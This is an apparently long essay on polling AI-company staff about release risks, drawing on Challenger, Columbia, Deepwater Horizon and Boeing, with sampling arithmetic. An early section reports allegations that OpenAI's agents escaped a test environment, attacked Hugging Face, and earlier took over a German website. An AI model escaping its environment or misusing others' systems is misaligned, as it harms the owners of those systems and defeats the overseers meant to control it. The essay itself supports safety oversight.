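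Fischer reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* that Florida's attorney general has accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. If the accusation is true, whether a poll could have helped depends on who suppressed the warnings. A poll that bypasses middle managers can help if they kept the warnings from the people who decide on releases. If those decision-makers suppressed the warnings themselves, a poll would make a difference only if the board or somebody outside the company also saw the results.

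### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's leaders seem not to have known in advance about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that officials were surprised by the attack and noticed it only well after it was over. The attack itself therefore looks like an unknown danger.

California disputes that OpenAI knew so little. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, calls the attack entirely foreseeable and blames an internal culture that puts growth before safety. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped from the test environment. The difference between ignoring and missing matters here because if employees saw the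 signs and did nothing, or told a manager who did nothing, a poll could have drawn out what they knew. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer.

California also quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Their warning is about where AI is heading and does not show that anyone told the company before July that its test environment was unsafe. A decision-maker who read it would not have known what to fix.

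There is stronger evidence that someone at OpenAI knew about an earlier incident, in which the company's agents took over a German website. According to the letter from Senator Blumenthal's office, outside researchers suggest that OpenAI became aware of it by June and took steps to cut off the agents' access. If so, at least a few employees knew weeks before the Hugging Face attack that agents could get out and misuse other people's systems. It is not clear whether they told senior leaders. A June poll asking staff what had gone wrong in recent tests might have alerted the deciders, but only if it reached those employees and they felt free to describe the incident.

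### Reasons to keep quiet

Most of the cases above became public because somebody had complained and later talked to a journalist or a lawyer. Concerns that employees never mention leave hardly any trace, so overruled concerns are bound to look more common in the public record than unspoken ones. The evidence for unspoken concerns is mostly indirect and consists of reasons employees might stay silent.

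One reason was money. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the threat to their shares, which he had not known about, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then released most former employees from the agreements. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI to describe its protections against retaliation and say who receives reports from staff. The agreements restrained former employees from speaking in public but didn't stop current employees from warning a manager. They may still have given staff an idea of the company's attitude to critics.

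The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Verge, in *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*, reported their claim that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signers wanted companies to give up agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, support a culture of open criticism, and not punish employees who go public after other channels have failed. They also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline and a board committee on safety.

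The letter is good evidence that some employees feared speaking under their own names. But it doesn't identify a specific release that anyone kept quiet about, so it can't show that a poll would have changed a decision. An anonymous poll would partly meet one of the four demands by giving staff a route to the board. It wouldn't reach regulators or an independent organisation unless the company shared the results with them.

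Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, shared a memo with the board after a major security incident, warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and secrets better against spies. By his account, as summarised by thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it. OpenAI later fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. His concern did reach the board, but a colleague who heard the story might decide not to write a similar memo, and a poll would then have to convey the warning instead.

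Something similar happened on a larger scale in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports the reasons the three say they were given. Korbak was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, although he was the company's technical contact for METR's inquiry. Wang was told she had accessed an executive's email; she said the company had given her the access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reports that Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

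OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

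The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The three have an interest in saying so, but their claim is plausible, because people who don't know why a colleague lost her job can't be sure what is safe to do. They also wrote that until then OpenAI's staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. If that is accurate, a poll in early 2026 might have found few unspoken concerns at OpenAI, at least among safety researchers, while one in November might have found many. The November poll would also have been harder to run, because staff had more reason to doubt a promise that nobody would trace their answers.

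### Signatures and resignations

Large numbers of employees have been willing to express general worries about AI. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, staff at the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. A copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The number from OpenAI had grown to 394 by October, according to Korbak and colleagues.

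The statement had support from management. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, Fortune (2026) reported, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Yet 267 of the signers on the July list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They may have been more worried about strangers on the internet than about their bosses. But if so many people prefer anonymity even when they agree with the chief executive, more would probably want it when they disagree about a launch.

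A petition gives a better idea of how many employees share a view than a journalist's sources do, but it records only agreement. It doesn't distinguish an employee who read the statement and disagreed from one who was on holiday. The signers also endorsed a policy for the whole industry, which is little evidence of what they think about any one model. Someone who thinks governments should be able to slow AI development may still be content with next month's release.

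Other employees resign, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026, warning publicly that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees, including Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, publicly confirmed some of his points. Polling Anthropic staff on whether AI might cause a catastrophe would have taught the company's leaders little, since senior staff say publicly that it might. The leaders would have learned more by asking how likely a particular release was to contribute to a catastrophe.

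Resignations can also distort a poll, because a company normally asks only current staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked there on the safety of highly advanced AI remained by August. Suppose that 20 of the original 30 had serious doubts about the company's direction, including all 14 who left. A poll would have found doubts among 67 percent of the group before the departures and 38 percent (6 of 16) afterwards. Executives could mistake the drop for growing confidence, although nobody had changed their mind.

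### Surveys of AI workers about speaking up

A good survey of staff at frontier companies could show how common unspoken concerns are. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who speak out, has designed one with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them, how their companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. AIWI has promised a report on the findings.

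Even good results would have limits here. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI does not compare companies. This protects respondents, but a company's board may not be able to tell whether its own staff are keeping quiet. Participation is also voluntary, and employees who have had a bad experience raising concerns may be more likely to take part. The survey asks about speaking up in general, so a company would still have to find out for itself whether anyone is holding back a concern about the model it is about to release.

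*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent fear of losing equity. These reasons are believable, but the 82 percent is not a usable estimate for frontier companies. "AI workers" could include anyone from a researcher at Anthropic to a developer at a small chatbot firm, and the figure means little without knowing how many people the agency asked and how it found them. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so an engineer who was once afraid to challenge an exaggerated sales claim in a meeting would count toward the 82 percent.

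## What staff surveys and warnings showed before accidents in other industries

Investigators of major accidents can question people under oath and read their e-mails. Their reports on accidents in spaceflight, oil drilling and aviation can therefore describe in detail who knew about a danger, whom they told and what happened next. No account of an AI company is as full. Before two of the accidents, staff had answered a safety survey. The reports help show whether staff answers reveal dangers that managers haven't heard about, and whether anyone acts on them.

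### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA to wait because cold would make the rings slower to seal.

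The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the argument over whether to launch. On a conference call the evening before, engineers at the contractor, Thiokol, explained that the worst leak of soot past an O-ring seal had come on the coldest launch to date, at 53 degrees Fahrenheit. The forecast for the morning was about 26 degrees. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, argued that the data didn't change the case for flying.

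Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch with a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision, and Thiokol told NASA it now recommended launching. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke up. Boisjoly testified that he "was never asked nor polled."

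Thiokol's managers spent hours discussing the concern before overruling it, but it never reached the people at NASA with the final say. The launch director and three more senior officials told the commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Mulloy spoke to one of them late that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but he didn't mention the O-rings because he considered the question settled at his own level.

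A count of the engineers' views, sent directly to the most senior officials, might have stopped the launch. The commission thought a clear statement of those views would probably have done so, and the launch director said he would have waited for warmer weather. Such claims are easier to make after an accident that killed seven people. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers were against the launch. But colleagues had told him that morning that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53 degrees, and he did not pass this on. He also had a signed document in which Thiokol recommended the launch. He did not know how many engineers still disagreed with that recommendation, but he could have learned this from a poll.

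Soon after noon on 27 January, having postponed the launch because of wind, NASA managers polled all the staff they considered relevant on whether a launch within 24 hours was feasible. Nobody raised a concern about the boosters. Thiokol's engineers in Utah did not meet to discuss the cold forecast until about an hour and a half later.

An earlier poll of those engineers might have been reassuring too. Boisjoly was worried about the joint but testified that he had been comfortable with flying in the conditions NASA had already tried. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that both engineers and managers had gradually come to accept damage to the rings as normal.

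Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night it was trying to prove that the motor wouldn't work. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to quantify it. A poll can ask for a rough probability, which is less than proof, though Boisjoly might not have given one either.

### The pictures of Columbia that nobody took

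The shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, again killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), staff made three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle. Two managers contacted the Defense Department without going through official channels. On 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. The managers she asked said they had none, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the engineers analysing the strike. A contractor's manager had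 told those engineers they needed a "mandatory" reason for requesting pictures, which they could hardly give without seeing the damage.

Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the analysis, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He mentioned NASA's posters urging staff to say so if something wasn't safe. He printed the e-mail and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. The next day his group considered adding a slide about the pictures to its briefing but decided against it. Members later told investigators that they feared ridicule from their peers and managers if they contradicted the prevailing view.

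On 24 January, so many engineers came to hear the group's findings that some stood in the hallway. An hour later, a manager summarised the findings for Ham's team without the charts. He mentioned a lot of uncertainty but said he saw no threat to the flight. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the foam strike. NASA's leaders seem to have had little idea that staff were reluctant to speak up. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) states that NASA's views of its own safety culture "did not reflect reality".

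These doubts were closer to unspoken concerns than the objections to the Challenger launch, but a badly worded poll would still have missed them. On 27 January a manager called Rocha and several other engineers to his office and asked whether they agreed that there was no safety-of-flight issue. They all did, but most structural engineers at the space centre still wanted the pictures. They could honestly hold both views because their analysis had found no fatal damage, but they had used a tool on a piece of debris 400 times larger than the standard one in its database. Asking staff anonymously whether the flight was safe might have produced the same unanimous answer, while asking what evidence they still wanted before the landing would probably have brought up the pictures.

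The question would also have had to be asked early in the flight. NASA later found that the shuttle Atlantis might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had established the damage before the seventh day. They cancelled the request for pictures on the seventh day. NASA has since adopted a formal procedure for dissent, but staff still have to come forward to use it.

### The survey on the Deepwater Horizon

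Five weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, workers on the drilling rig answered questions about its safety culture. The blowout on 20 April 2010 killed 11 people and injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). Transocean, which owned the rig and leased it to BP, had hired Lloyd's Register, a firm that inspects ships and industrial equipment, to study four of its rigs and its Houston headquarters, according to UPI's *Transocean workers worried about safety* (2010). Lloyd's Register told Energy Voice, a trade news site, that Transocean wanted to understand its safety culture before anything went wrong.

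Two inspectors visited the rig from 12 to 16 March. They held focus groups and individual interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman's summary of New York Times reporting. The survey was confidential but not anonymous, because the inspectors met the workers, and focus group members heard one another's answers.

Workers described unsafe behaviour even though they feared reprisals for reporting mistakes, according to *Workers on doomed rig voiced concern on safety* (2010), a Times story carried by the Bend Bulletin. Some thought that drilling took priority over planned maintenance. One worker, whom the Society of Environmental Journalists quotes from the same story, pointed out that the nine-year-old rig had never been in dry dock. Outside interviewers had evidently learned things that employees were afraid to report through normal channels. But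 Transocean's summary of the results described safety management on the rig as "relatively strong" and reported that the crew thought well of the managers on board, so an executive who read only the summary might have seen no reason to act.

The survey probably could not have prevented the blowout. On the last day, the crew and BP's representatives on the rig misread a pressure test and concluded that the well was sealed. No survey in March could have covered that test. The survey also belonged to Transocean, while BP made the main decisions about the well. It is unclear whether anyone with the power to stop the work saw the answers in time.

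In a separate assessment of the rig's equipment, Transocean's inspectors found that key parts had not had a full inspection since 2000, although guidelines required one every three to five years. Some of these parts were in the blowout preventer, which was supposed to shut off the well in an emergency. The workers' complaints about maintenance were less specific about what to fix, but they gave managers another reason to take the inspectors' finding seriously.

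### Boeing's surveys

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people (Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes*, 2020). In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor.

In November 2016, when certification of the 737 MAX was at its height, Boeing surveyed employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and were supposed to represent the FAA's interests. More than 520 took part. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that 39 percent believed they had experienced undue pressure, and that 80 percent of those had experienced it more than once. According to The Wall Street Journal, 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure, although more than 80 percent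 were confident that procedures existed to deal with it.

Boeing's managers therefore knew of the problem two years before the first crash. Its chief engineer testified that the company trained managers in how to treat these employees and that the FAA had audited its follow-up. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* (2019) reports that Boeing did not include the survey in the documents it formally gave Congress, which got it from an individual instead. When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39 percent, he stressed a more reassuring result, that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report pressure.

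The survey covered several airliners and asked about pressure in general, so Boeing could not have learned from it that MCAS was dangerous. But employees had raised concerns about MCAS, and a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator, with results he described as "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found that Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that the test had taken place. This was a hidden profile like the ones in Stasser and Titus's experiment. To uncover it, Boeing would have needed to ask staff about particular systems and send the answers to Teal.

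The FAA surveyed its employees in December 2019 about delegating certification work to Boeing. In July 2020, two members of Congress were still asking for the results, Claims Journal (2020) reported. After the findings came out, the FAA's administrator called it "completely unacceptable" that some employees doubted whether anyone took their safety concerns seriously, according to *FAA Oversight Employees Pressured by Manufacturers*. He promised a new programme for reporting safety concerns.

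In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight. That May Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing staff. Only 47 percent responded favourably to the statement "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). The other 53 percent may not all have seen standards slip, since some may have given a neutral answer and the "not" makes the statement easy to misread. But Boeing concluded that schedule pressure was "still significant", and it sent a summary to the FAA with its plan for improving safety. Boeing said in a statement quoted by Gulf News that it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up.

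Boeing and its engineers' union, SPEEA, also disagreed about who should oversee staff warnings. The union had proposed a reporting programme run jointly with the company and the FAA. It complained that Boeing's counterproposal would limit the union's and the FAA's roles in overseeing Speak Up, the company's internal reporting system (SPEEA, 2024).

### NASA's survey of pilots

The largest survey of this kind was NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS). Between 2001 and 2004, interviewers telephoned roughly 24,000 airline and private pilots, and about 80 percent of those they approached took part. The interviewers asked pilots how many hours they had recently flown and how often they had experienced specific events in that time, such as a bird strike or a near collision. NASA could then estimate how common each event was. It couldn't do this from voluntary reports, because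 nobody knows how many pilots see something and don't report it.

NASA then published almost nothing. In October 2007 the Associated Press reported that the agency had refused its request for the data, arguing that release could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. The AP's source said pilots had described some dangerous events at least twice as often as other monitoring systems had recorded them. Under pressure from Congress, NASA released part of the data on December 31, 2007, after removing details that might identify pilots.

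NASA's leaders also questioned the survey's methods, with some reason. In 2009, a National Research Council committee found weaknesses in the questions and advised against using the released data to measure trends across the aviation system. But the pilots had been willing to talk, and the survey's designers thought NASA should have published the results and let others judge them. An AI company with shares to sell could have similar commercial reasons to keep an alarming poll private.

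### How well safety surveys predict accidents

Psychologists have studied hundreds of workplaces to see whether answers to safety questionnaires predict accidents. The questionnaires measure what psychologists call safety climate, which is employees' shared impression of how much their organisation really values safety. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley, Wallace and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies. The correlation between safety climate and accidents or injuries was about −0.39 for a work group's average score, but only about −0.14 for one person's impression. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that a better climate always goes with fewer accidents. Group averages may predict accidents better because averaging cancels out some of the differences in individual temperament.

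Many such studies compare survey answers with injuries from the previous year. This can mislead, because people who have just seen a colleague get hurt may think worse of their employer. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne, Bergman and colleagues, 2010) examined separately whether safety climate predicts injuries and whether injuries predict climate. The correlation between climate and later injuries was about −0.24, which accounts for roughly 6 percent of the variation in injuries. The correlation between injuries and later climate was slightly stronger, at about −0.29. An earlier analysis by Clarke (2006) gave more support to prediction, finding a consistent relationship only in studies that measured climate first. The surveys seem to provide some information about future injuries, but much less than a company would need to decide on a single launch.

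Almost all of this research is about ordinary injuries, such as falls and cuts, because disasters are too rare to show a correlation. Ordinary injuries and disasters can have different causes. Before the blowout, the Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep a worker off the job. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean had paid more attention to personal safety than to the hazards of the drilling process, according to OHS Insider. Donald Winter, who led another inquiry into the blowout, said that making sure workers wear the right boots "really doesn't have much to do with system safety" (Insurance Journal, 2012).

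### The surveys that nobody remembers

Investigators look for warnings after an accident and usually find some. They rarely look at companies where staff gave the same warnings and nothing happened. Suppose 1,000 companies survey their staff and ten of them later have a disaster. The results are alarming at eight of those ten, but also at 396 (40 percent) of the other 990. An investigator who studied only the disasters would find alarming results in 80 percent of cases. Yet only eight of the 404 companies with alarming results, or 2 percent, would have a disaster. Alarming results would therefore double the estimated risk from 1 percent to 2 percent, which might justify a closer look but would not prove that managers ignored an obvious danger.

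These numbers are invented, but the problem affects every case above. At many companies, a third of the staff would probably report pressure from schedules. The pilots in NASA's survey described more dangerous events than anyone had counted, yet US airlines had some of their safest years while the agency held back the results.

A warning that comes before an accident can also be unrelated to it. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the 737 MAX, told Boeing's leaders in the summer of 2018 that overwork and schedule pressure were endangering safety, and he recommended halting production. He wrote to the board less than three weeks before the second crash and got no reply. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had contributed to either crash. Pierson may still have been right about the factory, where an FAA audit found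 many faults in 2024. But in his letters he did not predict the failure of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes, so they are not evidence that staff saw the crashes coming.

### From aircraft to AI models

Airlines make millions of flights a year, and most of the ways a flight can fail are familiar. A pilot who reports a near collision knows what one looks like, and researchers can compare the number of reports with other records. Employees judging a new AI model have much less to go on. The space shuttle is a closer comparison, since NASA had flown it only 24 times before the Challenger disaster. Even so, Boisjoly had photographs of soot from an earlier cold launch. Someone who fears that a model will find a new way around its safeguards may have no earlier failure to point to, so an AI company should probably trust its staff's reports of skipped tests and odd behaviour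 more than their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe.

The obstacles inside the organisation apply better to AI companies, because they have little to do with the technology. An AI researcher can also worry about going over a manager's head, or learn that a delay requires proof of danger. A disagreement among engineers can turn into a single confident recommendation by the time it reaches a chief executive. But AI companies may have fewer layers of management than NASA and its contractors did. A poll also adds less where everyone already reads the same complaints, and nearly 7,000 people at Google saw the message asking the company not to launch Bard.

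A release is also easier to reverse than a shuttle launch if the company runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users within days of releasing it. But a company can't recall weights it has published, or undo an attack that someone used the model to carry out in a few hours. In those cases it needs the poll results before the release, and it may have little time to collect them. Thiokol's engineers met about the cold forecast less than a day before the Challenger launch, so a poll that took a week to write and approve would have come too late to help them.

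## Choosing whom to ask and what to ask

Before the Challenger launch, NASA polled its staff too early and asked only whether a launch was feasible. An AI company could repeat both mistakes, or it could ask a good question of people who have never used the model.

### Testers, technical staff or everyone

The people who tested a model or built its safeguards know most about it. For estimating a probability, a few informed respondents are probably worth more than a representative sample. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, makes this argument about a different kind of staff survey in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He prefers employees who have thought about the question in some detail to an unbiased sample. Similarly, after its own survey of how much AI tools help technical workers, METR (2026) suggests that AI companies ask managers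 and productivity researchers before individual engineers. That advice doesn't carry over well to a poll on release risk, because managers are the people most likely to soften a warning before passing it up, and those deciding on the release already hear from them.

Asking only the testers also leaves out other employees who may know about risks. An infrastructure engineer may know that a colleague switched off some monitoring to save computing power, and a member of the sales team may know which customers plan to remove a safeguard. But if a company polls everyone and publishes one figure, the answers of people who know little can hide those of people who know a lot. Suppose 20 testers put the chance of a serious accident at 10 percent and 480 other employees put it at 1 percent. The median is 1 percent and the mean is 1.4 percent, and neither figure would alarm anybody. The company should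 therefore report the testers' answers separately.

The best compromise is probably to invite all technical staff and anyone else who worked on the release, and to make sure every tester is included. Secrecy between teams may make this difficult, since some employees may not know that the model exists, and a company may not want to show its most sensitive test results to a thousand people. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November assessment to avoid helping competitors. A company with such concerns could send the full form to staff who are allowed to see the results, and ask everyone else one or two questions that reveal nothing, such as whether they have seen anything about the company's models that worries them.

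Equity is a fairly weak reason to exclude people from the poll, because nearly all the staff at many AI companies hold some, and excluding them would leave hardly anyone to ask. Shareholders also lose money if a model causes a disaster. Having a project that depends on the launch is a more specific interest, and it varies between employees, so the company can ask about it and compare the groups. If people whose projects would suffer from a delay put the risk at a tenth of what everyone else does, whoever decides on the release should know that, though the gap may exist because those people know the model better.

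Respondents should have to state which version of the model they used and for how long, in bands broad enough not to identify them. In Anthropic's tests of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help with chemical and biological weapons, participants generally used an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Somebody who used only that version can judge what the model knows, but not how reliably the released model refuses. Even experienced testers can disagree widely, so a company that asks only one may get an unrepresentative answer. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4.

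### How a small sample misses rare knowledge

A random sample is good for estimating how common an opinion is, but bad for finding something that only a few people know. Suppose 5 of a company's 1,000 employees know of a flaw. If the company polls n people at random, the chance that it reaches at least one of the five is

1 − C(995, n) / C(1000, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b people out of a. A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − n/1000)^5, gives almost the same result. Each of the five has a chance of 1 − n/1000 of being left out, and the company misses the flaw only if all five are.

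| Employees polled, out of 1,000 | Chance of reaching at least one of the five |
| --- | --- |
| 16 | 8% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 200 | 67% |
| 450 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6. A company can get much better results from a small poll if it knows which team to ask. If the five employees who know about a danger all belong to a safeguards team of 12, inviting the whole team reaches all five. But this works only if the company has guessed the right team. Asking all 1,000 employees is safer, and at ten minutes each it takes about 170 hours, or roughly a month of one person's work.

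Even if the poll reaches the five, their answers may not visibly change the result. If each of them put the risk at 20 percent and everyone else put it at 1 percent, the mean would be only 1.1 percent and the median would still be 1 percent. So the form needs a space where they can write what they know, and somebody has to read every answer.

### People who don't answer

Some employees will not reply, and they may include those who know of the most serious problems. Suppose the company invites all 1,000 employees, but the five who know of a flaw in the model are nervous, and each has only a one in five chance of replying. The company then has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8^5) of hearing from at least one of them, about the same as if it had invited a random sample of 200 and everyone had replied.

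Non-response distorts a result when people's reasons for not responding are related to the answers they would have given. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe how this spoiled a METR experiment on whether AI tools speed up software developers. Participants had to do some work without AI, and a growing number of developers declined to take part for that reason. AI probably helped these developers a lot, so the researchers concluded that their estimate of the speed-up was likely too low. They also suspected that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour had changed who took part.

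It is hard to guess which way nonresponse will skew a poll on a release. Worried employees may stay away because they fear that someone will trace their answers, or they may be the only ones who care enough to answer. The company should therefore publish the response rate along with the result. Suppose 300 of 1,000 employees answer and 30 of them would delay the launch. That is 10 percent of respondents, but the share of all staff who would delay it could be anywhere from 3 to 73 percent. If 900 answer and 90 would delay it, the range is 9 to 19 percent.

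Only about 2 percent of the people METR e-mailed about its survey of technical workers responded, although the rate was much higher among METR's own staff and their contacts. Many participants complained of survey fatigue. A company that polls its employees during working hours should get a response rate far above 2 percent, especially if the form is short.

### When to send it

Employees can judge a release best once the test results are in, and a company can change its plans most easily before it announces a launch date. There may be little time between the results and the announcement. Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training but makes its final judgement about risk on the release candidate, the version it intends to ship. Staff polled much earlier would partly be judging a different model, while anyone who wanted a delay after the announcement would be asking the company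 to break a public promise.

The company therefore has to leave time for the poll in its schedule. For example, it could give staff a week to answer once the results on the release candidate are ready, then wait another two weeks before announcing a release date. The exact lengths matter less than giving the deciders time to run a test that respondents ask for. If the company changes the model or its safeguards after the poll, it can send respondents a description of the change and ask whether it affects their answers.

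*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model can already be helping to build its successor while outsiders know only the model before it. A company should therefore also ask its testers a few of the same questions before it gives a model to the rest of its staff. Hardly anyone will have used the model for long by then, so the answers will depend mostly on test results. A second poll before the public launch can draw on what employees have noticed in their daily work.

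### The dispute over a fourfold gain

A survey of the right people at the right time can still produce a number that nobody can interpret. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a survey of how much more productive the model made its technical staff than they would be without AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean (an average suited to multiples) "on the order of 4×". Anthropic said this was consistent with its own experience of the model.

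Greenblatt responded that outsiders knew almost nothing about the survey and couldn't tell what the figure meant. The Redwood Research post distinguishes several things that an employee might mean by a fourfold gain:

- The AI is as useful as making everyone at the company work four times as fast, without AI, at everything they do.
- It is as useful as making the company four times as large, with equally skilled people who have no AI.
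- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.
- AI does about three quarters of the work.

These gains differ greatly in value. Greenblatt thinks a company whose staff work four times as fast is much more productive than one with four times as many staff. The third meaning can be the most misleading, because people do different work when they have AI. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make small websites that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the websites take up a tenth of the week and the rest of the work goes no faster, the average speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9. The academic could honestly report a nearly fourfold gain, even if the websites hardly matter to the research.

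Greenblatt guessed about 1.55 for the first meaning and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. The difference matters for Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace of AI progress. In Greenblatt's rough model, if everyone works L times as fast, research speeds up by only L^0.55, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. About two thirds of AI progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs, so the overall pace is

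(2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3.

For L = 4 this comes to about 1.75, close to a doubling. For L = 1.55 it is about 1.2. The exponent is uncertain, and Greenblatt finds values of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With these, a true fourfold gain would multiply the pace by 1.3 to 2.1, which could put Anthropic well below or slightly above its threshold. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. Greenblatt estimated that it would take about a fivefold gain.

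Anthropic warned in the system card that gains on individual tasks don't translate directly into faster research. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* notes that Anthropic later published a longer account of its staff survey on Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic said that 130 employees had answered in March, that their median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, and that it thought the true figure was somewhat lower. When they answered, the respondents had used the model for five weeks at most.

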